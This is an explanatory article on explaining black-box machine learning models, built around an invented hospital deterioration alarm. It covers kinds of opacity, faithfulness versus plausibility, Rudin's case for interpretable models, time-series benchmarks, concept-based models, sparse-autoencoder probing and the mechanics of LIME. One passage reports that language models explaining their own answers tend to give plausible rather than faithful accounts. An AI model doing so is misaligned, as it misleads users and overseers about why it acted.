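# Explaining Black-Box Models: Opacity, Time Series and Model-Agnostic Methods

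## What makes a model a black box, and what it means to explain one

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to show people how and why a computer model produced a given output. Most of it concerns machine learning, where a computer works out a rule from examples instead of following one written by a programmer. These rules are often accurate, but people often can't read them. A black-box model is one whose workings are either hidden from the person asking or visible but too complex to follow. Opacity is the property that keeps people from knowing how or why a model produced an output.

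Researchers usually explain a black-box model with something small enough to take in within a minute: a ranking of the inputs, a short formula that behaves roughly like the model, or a slightly altered case that would have come out differently. These explanations are fairly easy to produce, but it is much harder to find out whether they match what the model does.

### What a trained model is

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes how a model is made. Researchers collect examples of inputs paired with the right answers. They choose a type of function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and give the weights starting values. A learning algorithm then runs the examples through the function, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and changes the weights to reduce the error. After many rounds, the function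 with its final weights is the trained model. The researchers test it on examples they had held back and put it to use if it does well.

In a neural network, the function consists of many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple curve. The result goes to neurons in the next layer, and the last layer gives the output.

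Suppose a hospital runs an alarm model on its patients' records. Each patient's record gains ten numbers every hour: vital signs such as heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation, and laboratory results such as potassium. The model takes in the last 48 hours of the record and returns a score between 0 and 1 for the patient's risk of getting dangerously worse. An alarm sounds if the score is above 0.8.

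The record is a time series, meaning measurements of one or more quantities in time order. Each of the ten quantities is a channel and each hour is a time step. A segment is a run of consecutive time steps treated as one unit, such as hours 40 to 47. Values in a series usually depend on earlier values of the same series, which statisticians call autocorrelation. For example, a patient whose heart rate is 120 at noon will probably not be at 60 by one o'clock.

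The hospital example is invented, but the size of its input is realistic. *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2019) sets up four standard prediction problems on intensive-care records. One is predicting death in hospital, and *Exploratory Analysis of Federated Learning Methods with Differential Privacy on MIMIC-III* (2023) describes its input as 17 clinical variables from a patient's first 48 hours. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values* (Che and colleagues, 2018) uses records of about the same duration with 33 variables. Some inputs are far larger. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* (2026) describes a warning system based on four vital signs at one-second resolution, which would produce 691,200 numbers in 48 hours.

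Hospitals already use models of this kind on ordinary wards. Kotula, Martin and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* that introducing these models is associated with lower morbidity and mortality, but that the models have high false positive rates. A nurse who hears the alarm therefore has good reason both to act on it and to doubt it, and people tend to ask for explanations in situations like this.

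### Why reading the weights does not help

The alarm takes in 48 × 10 = 480 numbers, so it is "high-dimensional", meaning that it has many inputs. This alone does not make a model a black box, as a linear model shows. Stein and Raidl give the usual definition: a function f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and f(cx) = c·f(x) for any constant c. Effects add up, and doubling an input doubles its effect. A linear alarm would have 480 weights, one for each reading, and anyone could multiply each reading by its weight to see what it added to the score. The list would be long, but each entry could be understood separately.

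A non-linear function breaks at least one of those two conditions, but there are many physiological reasons to use one. A rise in heart rate from 130 to 140 may matter even though a rise from 70 to 80 hardly does. Potassium is dangerous when it is too high or too low, and a single weight can't represent both risks.

Inputs can also interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. Molnar's textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* gives an example with house prices. A model predicts 150,000 for a small house in a bad location. A big house adds 100,000 and a good location adds 50,000, so a big house in a good location should come to 300,000. If the model predicts 400,000 instead, the extra 100,000 can't be attributed to size or location alone, because it appears only when the house is both big and in a good location.

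Non-linearity and interaction are easy to mix up, and a formula from *Functional Decomposition*, another chapter by Molnar, keeps them apart:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2 + e^x₁ − x₂ + x₁·x₂

The term e^x₁ is non-linear but involves only one input. The term x₁·x₂ is an interaction, so the effect of x₁ depends on x₂. When x₂ is 0, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds about 1.72 to the output. When x₂ is 3, the same change adds about 4.72. There is therefore no single answer to how much x₁ matters here, and any method that gives each input one score needs a rule for handling this variation.

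Two inputs form only one pair that could interact, but 480 inputs form 480 × 479 / 2 = 114,960 pairs and 18,316,960 groups of three. A neural network doesn't store these interactions in a list that someone could look up. Even a very small network for the alarm, with a single middle layer of 100 neurons, has 48,100 weights, not counting the constants. One weight might be 0.12 and connect the heart rate at hour 31 to neuron 57. Its effect on the prediction depends on what neuron 57 receives from the other 479 inputs, the curve it applies to the total, and what the other 99 neurons are doing. A printout of all the weights would therefore describe the model completely and exactly without explaining it to anyone. Molnar (2025) points out in *Methods Overview* that a single prediction in a larger network can take millions of multiplications, and that no human can follow them from input to output.

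### Secrecy, expertise and scale

Complexity is only one reason people cannot see into a model. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity: a company or state may keep the system secret, the person asking may lack the technical training to read it, or the opacity may come from the nature of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they work.

A hospital alarm can be opaque in all of these ways. The vendor may refuse to release the model's weights, and if it does release them, the nurse probably can't read them. Even the vendor's own engineer, who has the code and the weights, can't say why the alarm for bed 12 went off at three in the morning, because of the model's scale. A contract can end secrecy and a course can supply expertise, but neither solves the problem of scale, which most explanation methods are designed to address.

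*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes opacity in practice, where a competent person could understand the system but there are too many weights and connections to inspect, from opacity in principle, where no human is in a position to understand it. The paper holds that systems trained on large datasets are always highly opaque in practice and often opaque in principle too. Its claim about opacity in practice is hard to dispute, but whether a system is opaque in principle depends on what counts as understanding.

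Facchini and Termine argue in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* that opacity depends on who is asking and for what purpose, and they object to classifying types of model as transparent or opaque once and for all. A biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease will find a simple decision tree just as opaque as a neural network, because neither describes the mechanism. Facchini and Termine use the term link opacity for cases where a model conveys too little about the causes, mechanisms or laws behind the thing it predicts. Similarly, in a hospital, a perfect explanation of why a model sounded an alarm could still fail to explain why the patient is ill.

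*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) classifies opacity differently, using "shallow" for opacity that comes from power structures, "standard" for opacity that comes from the processing method, and "deep" for opacity about what information the data contain and how that changes with new methods or additional data. The deep kind probably matters more for privacy than for explaining an alarm. Stein and Raidl make a distinction that is more relevant to models like the alarm. They separate prediction opacity, which concerns what the finished function has picked up from the world, from learning opacity, which concerns how training produced that function. Training is sensitive to the starting weights and the training data, and each update affects the next. Because these features are basic to how networks learn, Stein and Raidl suspect that some of the opacity may be irreducible. Almost all the methods in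 common use explain the finished model rather than how it learned.

### Knowing every step and still having no words for it

Even if the engineer could follow all the arithmetic, a second difficulty would remain. *Position: Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* (De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) centres its argument on this difficulty. The paper calls a model structurally opaque when people do not understand its mathematical and computational structure, and semantically opaque when they cannot express its steps through the variables and inferences that experts in the field use. A model can have either kind of opacity without the other.

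Their running example is an engineer who monitors a machine with a model that predicts failure from temperature readings. The engineer thinks in terms of overheating, thermal stress (heat exposure adding up over time) and wear. The model has hidden states, which are lists of numbers it computes on the way to its output. De Felice and colleagues point out that the rule for updating those states could be simple enough for anyone to check each step, such as multiplying them by a fixed table of numbers, while the states still matched nothing the engineer has a name for. Conversely, a model might keep separate, correctly labelled values for overheating, stress and wear but connect them through a dense neural network. The engineer could then read each value but not see how one had influenced another.

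According to Facchini and Termine, the numbers lack names because weights have only an instrumental meaning, as whatever values made the prediction error small. Nothing in training rewards a network for using human concepts. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, add that people share concepts partly because they have to communicate with each other, which networks don't have to do. They also cite evidence that switching off a neuron that seems to stand for "wing" in a bird classifier barely changes its predictions. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) reports a stronger suggestion from the philosophers Alvarado and Humphreys, that some of these internal representations may be permanently unknowable.

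The alarm's inputs do have names, and "heart rate at hour 47" is meaningful. But De Felice and colleagues observe that clinicians may struggle to reason about "timestep 47" when they are thinking of the "onset of tachycardia" (an abnormally fast heartbeat), and an onset is a pattern across several hours. So an explanation that scores the 480 readings one by one can be correct and still leave the clinician to put the pattern together. De Felice and colleagues conclude that explaining a finished model is not enough and that designers should build the experts' concepts into the model from the start. That conclusion is contested, but it is hard to dispute the narrower observation that meaning in a time series often lies in stretches of time more than in single readings.

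### Explaining an output and justifying it

The nurse at bed 12 might want to know why the model gave this patient a score of 0.86, or whether to wake a doctor. These are different questions. Freiesleben and König distinguish justifications, which are good reasons for a decision, from explanations, which are the actual reasons. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly says that a justification tells people why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system made it.

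An explanation of the alarm might be that blood pressure fell over the last six hours while heart rate climbed, and that the model gives this combination a high score. A justification might be that, in a trial on the same ward, most patients with scores above 0.8 got worse within a day. The justification leaves out blood pressure and the model's inner workings, but it may be more useful than the explanation for deciding whether to wake the doctor. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) reports that some writers take this view in medicine. They hold that clinicians care more about whether a source is trustworthy than about how it arrived at its information, so accuracy and proper validation can be enough.

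This seems right but incomplete, because a track record covers patients in general, not the particular patient in bed 12. If an explanation showed that the score of 0.86 came from a loose sensor that recorded an oxygen saturation of zero, the reason to act on this alarm would be gone, even though the track record would be as good as before.

The distinction predates modern machine learning. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, Swartout's XPLAIN program of 1983 was one of the first systems to make it. The review also warns that justifications can be deceptive. "The best physicians in the country designed this system" may persuade a nurse to rely on an alarm without helping the nurse understand when it fails. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) nevertheless argues that, for credit scoring, justification is the proper standard for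 protecting people's rights. It suggests that a language model could write the justifications from the facts of the case and the output of explanation tools. The paper itself calls the results "seemingly convincing", so the review's warning applies to them too.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is how well it matches what the model actually does, while its plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on distinguishing the two, using an example in which an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A second program is added to a model to write a paragraph explaining each decision, and it is trained on explanations written by people. The program will learn to write the kind of paragraph people write, but nothing makes that paragraph match what the model does.

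The loose sensor illustrates the same point. "Falling blood pressure and rising heart rate" would be a plausible but false explanation of the alarm. "The model reacted to a zero at hour 46" sounds odd, but it is the explanation that would lead someone to check the sensor. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. People are less likely to look for an error when an explanation makes sense.

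Language models have made such stories easy to produce. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that when these models explain their own answers, they lean towards plausibility, possibly because part of their training rewards responses that people like. De Felice and colleagues similarly warn that when language models explain time series predictions, the text can use all the right clinical vocabulary without any basis in the model that made the prediction.

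Faithfulness is hard to measure because, for most models, nobody has a list of the true reasons to compare an explanation with. Researchers use indirect tests instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so measuring it remains an open problem. It is also unclear how faithful an explanation should be, since a short explanation of a model with 48,100 weights has to leave out nearly everything. Freiesleben and König accept this and say that each method describes some aspect of the model and neglects others. In the debate collected in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), defenders of explanation in medicine compare it to the ideal gas law, which simplifies a great deal but still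 helps people understand gases. The comparison works only if people know what the simplification left out, and users of explanation methods often don't, whereas physicists know roughly when the gas law fails.

### The main types of explanation

Some models, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula with a few terms, need no separate explanation because their designers kept them simple enough to read. A post-hoc explanation is one that somebody computes after training, without changing the model. It isn't always clear which models are simple enough to read, and Molnar calls only the very simplest entirely interpretable.

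Post-hoc methods can be model-specific or model-agnostic. Model-specific methods use the internals of one type of model, such as the weights of a neural network. Model-agnostic methods work on any model because they only feed it inputs and read its outputs. Molnar describes the model-agnostic steps: take some data, change it, get the model's predictions for the changed data, and aggregate the results. For bed 12, someone could replace the last six hours of blood pressure with normal values and run the model again. If the score drops from 0.86 to 0.41, those six hours of readings mattered to the prediction.

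That result is local because it concerns one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across many cases, for example that, on average, blood pressure affects the alarm more than temperature does. A channel that has little effect on average can still determine a single prediction.

Explanations come in three main forms:

- An attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to an output, such as +0.20 for the blood pressure at hour 47. Shapley values are a well-known kind.
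- A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one, either everywhere or near one input. The method LIME fits one near a single input, and people read the simple model in place of the original.
- A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input, usually as close as possible to the original, that would have produced a different output. For bed 12 it might be the same record with blood pressure 15 points higher since hour 42, which would have kept the alarm silent.

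Many of these methods have to "remove" an input to see what happens without it. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so a replacement value (often called a baseline) has to take its place. This could be zero, the patient's own average, or a reading from another patient, and each choice can give a different explanation. A careless choice also produces an input unlike any the model would receive in use. Freiesleben and König consider this a serious problem, because models that fit the same data equally well can disagree completely about cases far from that data. Such inputs are very easy to create by accident with time series. Because of autocorrelation, changing the heart rate at a single hour from 120 to 70 without changing the neighbouring readings can give a record that no patient would produce.

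## Why people want explanations that work on any model, and the alternatives

Many people want model-agnostic methods, either for convenience or because they have no other way to examine a model. Critics of these methods would rather build interpretable models, study the internals of existing ones, or put the effort into testing.

### Keeping the explanation separate from the model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, made what is now the standard case for explanations that work on any model. Their first argument is about accuracy. People can hold only so much in mind at once, so a model they can understand as a whole has to be small, and small models do badly at some tasks. For example, a short list of rules can't cover the vocabulary needed to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, let alone handle negation. If explaining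 is a separate step, developers can use whichever model predicts best.

A model-agnostic method also lets people choose the form of the explanation. A decision tree offers little beyond a path through the tree. With a model-agnostic method, a nurse could see the two readings that raised the hospital alarm's score most, and an engineer debugging the same alarm could also see the ones that lowered it. People differ in how much they will read. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently analysed 29,050.

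A model-agnostic explanation doesn't have to use the model's own terms. Many text models turn each word into a list of numbers that people can't interpret, but the explanation method can delete whole words and report its results in words. This is especially useful for time series. A method can replace a whole segment, such as blood pressure from hour 40 to hour 47, and give it a single score, however the network processes the individual readings.

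Finally, the same explanation format can work for many models. Ribeiro and colleagues explained how two classifiers judged the sentence "This is not bad." One was a simple formula with a weight for each word, and the other was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step. Both explanations were bar charts of word weights, so anyone could compare them. A hospital could compare its old alarm with a proposed replacement in the same way, and nurses wouldn't have to learn a new display after the switch. But the format can't show how words work in combination. The LSTM's chart gives "bad" a positive weight because only "not" and "bad" together made the sentence positive, and a chart with one bar per word can't show the effect of a pair.

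Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A flexible model may use the same input differently in different cases, so explanations of separate predictions can seem to contradict each other. The law may require an exact explanation, which could rule out a black box. They also accept that an interpretable model may be the better choice when it is just as accurate. Much of their disagreement with the critics is therefore about how often interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes.

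### When queries are all an examiner has

People outside the company that owns a model have a more basic reason to want these methods. Many commercial models run on the owner's servers, and customers pay to send inputs and receive outputs. A hospital, regulator or journalist using such a model can't read its weights or retrain it, so unless the company cooperates, they can explain it only through its inputs and outputs.

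COMPAS is a proprietary system that scores how likely people are to be arrested again, and US courts use it in parole and bail decisions. Rudin (2018) notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that its documentation suggests people could understand the formula if the company released it. Without access to the formula, journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate model to the scores, found that race mattered in the surrogate, and accused COMPAS of depending on race.

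Rudin thinks they should not have drawn that conclusion. Age and criminal history correlate with race, so a surrogate can reproduce the scores fairly well by using race even if the original formula never does. COMPAS also seems to be non-linear, which a linear surrogate can't capture. Anyone who works from outputs alone risks the same mistake, though being able to send queries would reduce the risk. An examiner who could submit the same record twice, changing only the person's race, would learn whether race entered the formula directly, but not whether other inputs were proxies for it.

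### The case for models people can read

Rudin's main argument is that, for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models, which designers constrain so that users can follow them. If an explanation matched a black box everywhere, it would be a copy of the model and nobody would need the original. So every simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and users usually can't tell which those are.

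Explanations can also leave out too much. Rudin shows two nearly identical heat maps for one photograph, marking where a network found evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute". The maps show which part of the picture the network used but not how it used it. Complicated models also make user errors more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, and if clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

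The argument that explanations must be wrong is stronger against surrogates than against single queries. If replacing six hours of blood pressure readings lowers the alarm's score from 0.86 to 0.41, that result is an exact fact about the model. Drawing a general lesson from it is riskier, and here theory gives Rudin some support. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proves that several popular kinds of explanation reveal nothing about a model's other predictions unless the model is already fairly simple.

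Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs. In her team's project to predict electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms they tried differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly.

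COMPAS is Rudin's other main example. An algorithm called CORELS searched data from Broward County, Florida, and found a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. The model was about as accurate as COMPAS.

Rudin suggests a law against using black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Neither rule would help someone who must examine a proprietary system today, and Rudin concedes that only policy can remove the commercial incentive for secrecy.

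### How much accuracy interpretable time-series models lose

Success with criminal records doesn't guarantee success with time series, because a single heart rate reading from hour 31 means much less than an input such as "number of prior offences". In *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) directly compared interpretable and black-box forecasters on four datasets from electricity transformers and one of weather measurements. Each model used 96 past time steps to predict between 96 and 720 future ones. The table gives the mean squared error averaged over the five datasets, where lower is better.

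| Forecaster | What its design lets people see | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| TQNet | Black box | 0.343 |
| IB-Forecast | Which segments it used, plus a typical repeating pattern | 0.344 |
| CycleNet | Black box | 0.347 |
| PatchTST | Black box | 0.356 |
| PatchDecomp | The contribution of each segment | 0.358 |
| iTransformer | Black box | 0.358 |
| DLinear | The weights of a linear formula | 0.407 |
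| TFT | Weights on channels and time steps | 0.420 |

Zheng and colleagues' IB-Forecast is practically tied with the best black box. PatchDecomp is about 4% behind the leader and level with iTransformer, which fits the claim in *PatchDecomp* (Tomioka and Yoshimura, 2026) that its accuracy is comparable to that of recent methods. These results are good evidence that a forecasting model can show which parts of the past it used without losing much accuracy.

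Whether this proves Rudin right depends on what counts as interpretable. IB-Forecast divides the input into segments, selects between 14% and 20% of them in the main tests, and passes only those to a neural network. People can see which segments were selected, along with the typical pattern and overall level of the series, but not how the network turned the selected segments into a forecast. Rudin makes much the same complaint about heat maps.

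DLinear is the only model in the table that people can read in the traditional sense, and its error is about 19% higher than TQNet's. Even DLinear isn't easy to read, since a map from 96 past values to 96 future ones has 9,216 weights. Its results vary a lot between datasets. On one set of transformer data, its error was 0.456, against 0.469 for the black box PatchTST. On another, its error was 0.559, while the best model's was 0.378. A hospital or grid operator therefore can't tell from an average whether a linear model would be good enough for their own data. The only way to find out is to train both a linear model and a black box and compare them, which is a good argument for Rudin's weaker rule.

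Built-in explanations also need checking. Zheng and colleagues masked all but the inputs that each explanation ranked highest and measured how far the forecast moved. With TFT on one dataset, it moved more than twice as far from the original as when they masked every input, so TFT's weights were a very poor guide to its forecasts there. PatchDecomp also scored badly on two of the three datasets, though this is harder to interpret. Even DLinear's attributions, which follow exactly from its formula, got only a modest score on one dataset, because its forecasts depend a little on many inputs and the test keeps only a few.

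A good forecast doesn't show that its explanation works. When Zheng and colleagues disconnected IB-Forecast's selection of segments from its forecasts, the error barely changed, but the model no longer selected any segments, so users would have received an empty explanation.

For classification, where the model assigns a whole series to a category, the recent evidence is less direct. *SEA-Net* (Rehman and Mondal, 2026) examined MILLET, a classifier that scores how much each time step supports each category. Replacing the scoring part with ordinary averaging removed only 1,041 of MILLET's 423,707 weights, so the explanation adds almost nothing to the model's size. The paper's own version has about a tenth as many weights as MILLET and was 81.0% accurate across 85 datasets, against MILLET's 82.7%. Both models explain their predictions in the same way, so interpretability doesn't account for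 the gap. A wider version of the paper's model reached 82.9%.

Other comparisons have a similar limitation. *INSHAPE* (2026) reports the best average accuracy on 128 datasets for its classifier, but the classifier and its six competitors all used shapelets, which are short characteristic pieces of a series. *Temporal Sepsis Modeling* (2026) is closer to the hospital alarm example. It describes an interpretable model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from 98 variables summarising the patient's record. The best random forest (a large collection of decision trees) used 996. The paper calls the interpretable model's accuracy competitive with that of an LSTM. As in Rudin's work on the power grid, much of the work went into constructing meaningful inputs.

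### Building models from experts' concepts

De Felice and colleagues share Rudin's preference for interpretable design, but they also call for what they term semantic alignment. Under this proposal, a model's internal variables should match the concepts experts use, and experts should be able to restrict how those concepts affect one another.

For the hospital alarm, the model would first turn the readings into concepts such as "tachycardia" or "worsening circulation". A second part would predict how these concepts change over the next few hours, and a third would calculate the risk score from them. De Felice and colleagues distinguish concepts that describe the present state from those whose future values the model must predict. A predicted concept has to keep the same meaning as the model predicts further ahead. Otherwise, a label such as "worsening circulation" would become misleading,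 even if it was accurate at first.

They suggest training the model to reduce a combined error:

L = α·L_task + β·L_concept + γ·L_prop

L_task is the error in the final prediction, L_concept is the error in recognising concepts from the data, and L_prop is the error in predicting how concepts develop. α, β and γ set how much each error counts. If designers leave out L_prop, the concepts can drift over time even when the model recognises each one correctly at the start.

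The strongest argument for this design is that users could intervene. A nurse who saw that the model had recorded "low oxygen" because of a loose sensor could correct that one concept, and the model would update its later estimates. An attribution might help the nurse find the mistake but would not give the nurse a way to correct it.

Someone has to supply the labels, possibly for every concept at every hour. To reduce this work, De Felice and colleagues suggest that language models could do some of the labelling and that experts could label only every few time steps. A list of concepts may also leave out something the prediction needs, so they suggest adding a path that lets other information bypass the concepts. They think people overstate the trade-off with accuracy.

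*ConceptTS* (2026) measures the effect of such a bypass in a forecasting model whose concepts came from a language model. As the forecasts relied more on the bypass, the average error fell by about 17%, from 15.35 to 12.71. Meanwhile, the error of forecasts made from the concepts alone rose from 0.5% above the full model's to 161% above it. By that point the concepts explained the forecast poorly, even if their names made sense. De Felice and colleagues acknowledge that this leakage is an open problem in time series. *ConceptTS* also found that adding more concepts with the bypass closed steadily reduced the error. This approach is more promising, although it gives users more concepts to read.

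### Looking inside the model

Other researchers leave the model unchanged and try to work out what its internal numbers represent. *Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) does this for Chronos-T5-Large, a forecasting model with 710 million weights. It examines the model's activity at six points. At each point, the activity is a list of 1,024 numbers, and a single number can take part in many patterns. Mishra trained a sparse autoencoder for each point. This is a second network that learns to rewrite the list as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and then to reconstruct the list from them. Each autoencoder had 8,192 features, with at most 64 active at a time. The hope is that each feature will represent something recognisable, such as a rising trend.

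Mishra named the features by running Chronos on artificial series with known properties and checking which features became active for each property. This named 8,462 of the 49,152 features, or 17.2%. In the middle of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the past values, 1,024 features tracked sudden upward jumps and only 45 tracked seasonal patterns.

Mishra then switched off one feature at a time and measured the change in forecast error using CRPS, which scores a forecast given as a range of possible values (lower is better). The error rose in all 392 tests. In the middle layer, the typical increase was 1.26 and the largest was 38.61. Switching off 64 features together in that layer raised the error from 2.61 to 25.32. Mishra concludes that, on the electricity data used in these tests, Chronos depends more on detecting abrupt changes than on recognising repeating patterns.

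The last encoder layer had the most named features, but switching off 64 of them lowered the forecast error from 3.62 to 2.73. Mishra suggests that these features may help with other kinds of data. In a larger test there, switching off any one of 200 features raised the error by almost the same amount (2.37 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03), yet removing them cumulatively left the error flat at about 3.6. The autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction may have caused most of the increase, whichever feature was off. If so, the perfect record of 392 out of 392 is weaker evidence than it seems. The middle layer provides better evidence because the effects there differed so much between features.

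Two other studies show why finding information inside a model isn't enough. In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested nine forecasting models on pairs of artificial series that differed in one property, such as the slope of a trend. In 42 of 63 combinations of model and property, they could recover the property from the model's internal activity almost as well as the data allowed. But when they changed the property in the input, the median change in the forecast was 0.46 of what it should have been, and three models responded to a change in slope in the wrong direction.

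In *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026) studied Toto, a model that forecasts measurements from computer systems. They replaced some of its internal activity with activity recorded while it processed series with sudden bursts. Their readout of burstiness rose as intended, but the forecasts did not consistently become burstier.

All of this work requires the model's weights and the ability to record and overwrite its activity while it runs. That is possible with Chronos and Toto because anyone can download them. The vendor of a hospital alarm could do the same with its own model, but a hospital with only a paid connection to that model could not. People with full access still need to compare inputs and outputs, which is how Yang and colleagues found the weak and reversed responses.

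### Testing instead of explaining

Some writers doubt that explaining models is worthwhile, particularly in medicine. The philosopher Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They had good evidence that it did work, and London thinks we should judge medical software the same way. If regulators insisted on explanations, patients might get a less accurate tool and gain little in return.

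In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) add that current methods can't reassure anyone about an individual decision. A heat map may highlight part of an X-ray, but the clinician still has to guess which feature there affected the model's output, and people tend to assume it was the one they would have noticed themselves. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend thorough validation instead. Validation also works on any model, because testers need only its outputs and a record of what happened to the patients.

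De Felice and colleagues reply that accurate predictions alone are well known to be insufficient evidence that a model is reliable when the stakes are high. In one of Rudin's examples, researchers found that a neural network for reading X-rays was responding to the word "portable" printed on the images, which identifies the type of machine. This shortcut could improve the network's accuracy on more images from the same hospitals, but that accuracy could drop when a hospital bought new equipment. Rudin believes that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the shortcut.

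Testing in other hospitals might also reveal such a problem, but a fall in accuracy wouldn't by itself show that a printed word was the cause. Testers could use an explanation to decide what to check, and it wouldn't have to be very reliable, because a wrong hint would waste only one test. A nurse deciding whether to ignore an alarm has no time to run that test, so an explanation used that way must be much more reliable.

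## How the main model-agnostic methods work

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) fits 26 explanation methods into one scheme, in which each method simulates removing inputs. The methods differ in how they remove an input, which model behaviour they explain, and how they summarise the results. The scheme includes LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used methods.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which builds a surrogate that only has to match the model near one input. For the hospital alarm, the steps could be:

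1. Divide the record into parts that people recognise, such as the ten channels. A row of ten digits then describes any altered record, with 1 for a channel left alone and 0 for a channel switched off. The patient's real record is a row of ten 1s.
2. Make thousands of altered records by switching channels off at random, which means putting replacement values, such as normal readings, in place of the real ones.
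3. Run the alarm on every altered record and note the score.
4. Give each altered record a weight, which is larger the closer the record is to the original.
5. Fit a linear formula with only a few terms that predicts the scores from the digits, and report its coefficients.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, L measures how badly g imitates f near the input x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The linear version uses

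L = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z is an altered record, z′ is its row of digits, and D is the distance between z and the original record. The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ribeiro and colleagues limit complexity by allowing at most K terms in the formula.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME identified "Posting", "Host" and "Re" as important to the prediction, though these words have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection, so its accuracy didn't show how well it would classify other text.

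The choice of parts limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that switching patches of a picture on and off can't explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tone belongs to the whole picture. Similarly, if each part is a whole channel, the explanation can't show that the alarm reacted to a sudden drop at hour 44.

### How LIME's settings change the answer

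Suppose a simplified alarm depends only on high heart rate and low blood pressure. It outputs 0.1 with nothing known, 0.3 with only high heart rate, 0.2 with only low blood pressure, and 0.8 with both. LIME can use only four possible records, and the patient's record is the one that scores 0.8.

With a very wide kernel, all four records count equally, and the best-fitting linear formula gives heart rate a coefficient of 0.4 and blood pressure 0.3. With a very narrow kernel, the record with both parts switched off hardly counts, so the coefficients approach 0.6 and 0.5, the drops in the score when only that part is switched off. If switching off each part halves a record's weight, the coefficients are about 0.47 and 0.37. Each answer is correct for its kernel width. The narrow kernel describes small departures from this patient's record, while the wide one averages over records that are less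 like it.

In real software, a very narrow kernel causes a different problem. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, explained one prediction of a random forest trained on data about wines. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero, because the software also penalises large coefficients and this penalty dominates the fit when nearly all the samples have weights close to zero. Changing the width from 0.75 to 100 altered the ranking of the inputs.

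In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) derived mathematically what LIME's default version for numerical tables computes. This version divides each input's range into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. An altered value counts as "on" if it falls in the same bin as the original. Some of their results are reassuring. If the black box is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the true ones, and an input that the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise.

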